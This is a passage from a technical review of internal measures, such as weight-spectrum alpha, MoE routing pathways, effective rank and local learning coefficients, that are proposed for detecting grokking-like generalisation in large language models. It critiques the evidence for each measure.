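where $L$ is the number of weight matrices. A lower value should mean a better network. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and published accuracy on ImageNet. The norms are averages over layers on a logarithmic scale.

| Family | Networks | Weight norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
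| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet, larger set | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Depth could explain much of these strong correlations. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, the shallowest network was the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate, so the number of layers would also rank them well by accuracy.

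Results were less consistent across a wider collection of image networks. This table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains. It does not show whether the relation has the right sign.

| Family and dataset | Networks | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet, ImageNet | 14 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 12 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
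| VGG, ImageNet | 12 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| DLA, ImageNet | 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| ResNet, photographs of birds | 6 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Martin and colleagues conclude that power-law measures do somewhat better overall, but their summary covers only families in which the measures rose with test error, so it can't show how often the measures fail. It also gives an average $R^2$ of about 3.9, which is impossible because $R^2$ cannot exceed 1. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing networks of very different designs.

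The study had no test accuracies for the language models, so it relied on their known order of quality. OpenAI's GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better text. Weighted alpha was 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT2-small, wrongly ranking GPT as better, and both norms gave the same wrong order. Many of GPT's layers had unusually small spectral norms, which made it look better on these measures. The plain average of alpha ranked the two models correctly, but the study found it less useful for ranking good networks within a family, so someone who did not already know which model was better would not know which measure to trust.

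The plain average also barely distinguished the larger GPT2 models. It was 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81 for the medium, large and extra-large versions.

### Low alpha in gpt-oss

In 2026, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* applied the same kind of analysis to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. Both had unusually many layers with alpha below 2, which is a sign of overfitting under the current theory. The paper suggests that this may hurt performance in unpredictable ways, but reports no measured loss.

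A low alpha alone may not indicate a problem. The paper's own modular addition transformer had several matrices below 2 at its peak test accuracy. Values below 2 also appeared in the first networks analysed under the theory, where nearly all exponents lay between 1.5 and 5, and Martin and colleagues predicted that smaller values would go with better models. A more direct test would be to edit the suspect layers of gpt-oss and measure benchmark scores, much as Prakash and Martin did when they removed correlation traps from a collapsed MNIST network.

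### Routing pathways in a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) used these choices to look for a shift from memorising to generalising across ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters.

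A training passage's pathway is the list of its most heavily used experts in every layer, in order. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, if one passage uses experts 3 and 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 2 in the third, and another differs only in using expert 4 in the second, the distance between their pathways is 1. A second measure, pathway consistency, compares the experts chosen in neighbouring layers for the same passage.

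Generalisation here means each checkpoint's benchmark accuracy after a little extra training in following instructions. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and this accuracy across checkpoints.

| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | +0.92 | −0.04 | +0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | +0.98 | −0.07 | +0.55 |
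| Commonsense | −0.98 | +0.98 | +0.64 | −0.58 |
| Chemistry | −0.93 | +0.99 | +0.79 | −0.33 |

Different passages took more similar routes as accuracy rose, after the loss on those passages had levelled off. Both pathway measures also use only training text, so they could be easy to use as monitors. The paper's formula for consistency gives lower values for smoother routes, but in its table and most of its text, higher values mean smoother routes.

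The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they include only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise and so are confounded by training time. They also seem to rest on very few checkpoints. The rank correlation for mathematics, 0.9487 in size, is exactly what four checkpoints give if their order is perfect except for one tie. Over the whole of pretraining, the relation changes sign. Pathway distance was low at first, when nearly all passages took the same route, then rose and later fell again.

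Li, Fan and Zhou call the delay between a low training loss and better benchmark accuracy "local grokking", because it occurs at different times for different groups of data. But they grouped test questions by the approximate checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so a sudden rise in accuracy within a group is partly a result of the grouping. They also count a passage as memorised if its loss becomes low and stays low, which can happen before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might count this as generalisation.

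### Effective rank rises and falls

The effective rank of a language model's activations both rises and falls during pretraining. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked it across public checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They computed it from the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage.

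Effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still increasing, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. Meanwhile, the training loss fell almost steadily. In the largest OLMo-2 model studied, effective rank rose and fell once more late in pretraining.

To relate these phases to behaviour, they used Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters. They measured memorisation by how closely the model's probabilities matched the frequencies of phrases in its training text. This match was closest late in the rise of effective rank. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the rise and the later fall. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, improved mostly during the fall. The correlation between rank and accuracy would therefore be positive during the rise and negative during the fall.

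The later fall resembles the fall in rank when small networks grok. But TriviaQA is an awkward test of generalisation, since a model can only recall facts it has stored. Also, a few directions were not enough to preserve accuracy, unlike in the modular addition transformer described earlier. Keeping only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's activations cut its SciQ accuracy from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten left it at 85%.

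The researchers also reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy loss. The later fall occurred only when some tokens were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Compression can therefore come from uneven token frequencies and a narrow representation, without the model switching from storing examples to learning a rule.

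Whether further training after pretraining improves a model can depend on how performance is measured. In an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the effective rank. The model then solved more of a set of mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

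### Learning coefficients of models and attention heads

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) in a language model with about 3 million parameters, as well as in the regression model mentioned earlier. They divided training at each point where the LLC briefly levelled off, which gave five stages.

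In the first two stages, the model learned which tokens often follow one another, and then longer common phrases. In the next two, it formed an induction circuit out of attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace", a later "Ada" leads the circuit to predict "Lovelace". Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. The evidence is a match in timing, not a correlation with a test score. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that researchers had not determined the main changes in the fifth stage.

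*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applied the measure to single heads by holding all other weights fixed. In the second layer of a similar model, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more short token patterns, while those with lower coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with the same function also had similar coefficient curves throughout training.

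This is the closest parallel to the contrast between memorising and rule-following in small networks. But a memorised phrase is also useful on new text if it is common, so a high coefficient in a head doesn't mean that the head generalises badly. The study does not test whether heads with high coefficients generalise badly.

Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Removing each head in turn supported this difference, since the head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

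In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many checkpoints. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress without raising the loss. For compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over much of training. This is a useful check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. But the study did not compare the estimates with performance on new tasks.

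### Neurons that affect rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for specialised neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and related models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and recorded the average absolute change in loss on rarer English words. About 1.7% of the neurons had an especially large influence, while 87% had very little. The influential group was absent early in training and became more distinct as training continued.

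The measure shows that these neurons matter for rare words, but a neuron that mattered equally for common words would also qualify. It uses absolute changes, so it does not distinguish neurons that make rare words more likely from neurons that make them less likely. The only performance measure is the loss on individual tokens, so the result does not show whether models with more of this specialisation generalise better. The paper says only that this specialisation and heavy-tailed weights are potentially correlated.

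### Why large models are harder to study

Researchers can't apply measures built on a known solution to large pretrained models, because no complete solution is available for language. Barez and colleagues write that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Researchers can identify parts such as induction heads, but they can't delete everything except "the algorithm" and measure the loss that remains.

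Training conditions also change along with the model. Later checkpoints come after training on different text, often at a different learning rate. All Pythia sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so a pattern that appears in every size could come partly from that order.

Independent runs are scarce because pretraining is expensive. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows training through 19 checkpoints of a single Pythia-1.4B run. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides fifty runs and finds training largely stable, except for a few outlier seeds. Public runs can also have technical faults. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) excludes one of five GPT-2 seeds because of a known problem, and recalculates Pythia's outputs at higher numerical precision because of a separate problem.

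Finally, some measures take a lot of computation to estimate. Effective rank needs about 10,000 passages per checkpoint, and the computation grows with the square of the layer's width. The LLC requires repeated sampling of weights around every checkpoint, and the estimate depends on the sampling settings, as it does in small networks. For a related quantity, *Embryology of a Language Model* used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$. For the loss $w^2$, those settings would give an LLC of 0.08 instead of the true 0.5. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

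### Do the small-scale findings carry over?

The same measures may be useful in large pretrained models because similar changes appear in small and large networks. Language models learn frequent phrases before they form circuits that work on new sequences, and attention heads that follow simple rules have lower learning coefficients than heads that store many patterns. Internal measures can also keep changing after the loss on a group of examples has levelled off. Studying induction heads can make the comparison more exact, because researchers know what these heads compute and can measure their formation at each checkpoint.

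The argument against grokking in pretraining is that grokking depends on conditions that pretraining mostly lacks, especially a small training set that the network sees many times. A model that keeps receiving new text has less opportunity to fit a fixed set of answers and then replace them with a rule. The linear model of effective rank also shows that a curve resembling grokking can have a different cause.

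Current evidence supports using these measures to find when a large model's internal organisation changes, but not using their values to infer how well the model generalises. Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from that of scale by training otherwise identical language models on either a small, repeated collection of text or a stream of new text, then comparing the measures at equal loss on held-out passages.
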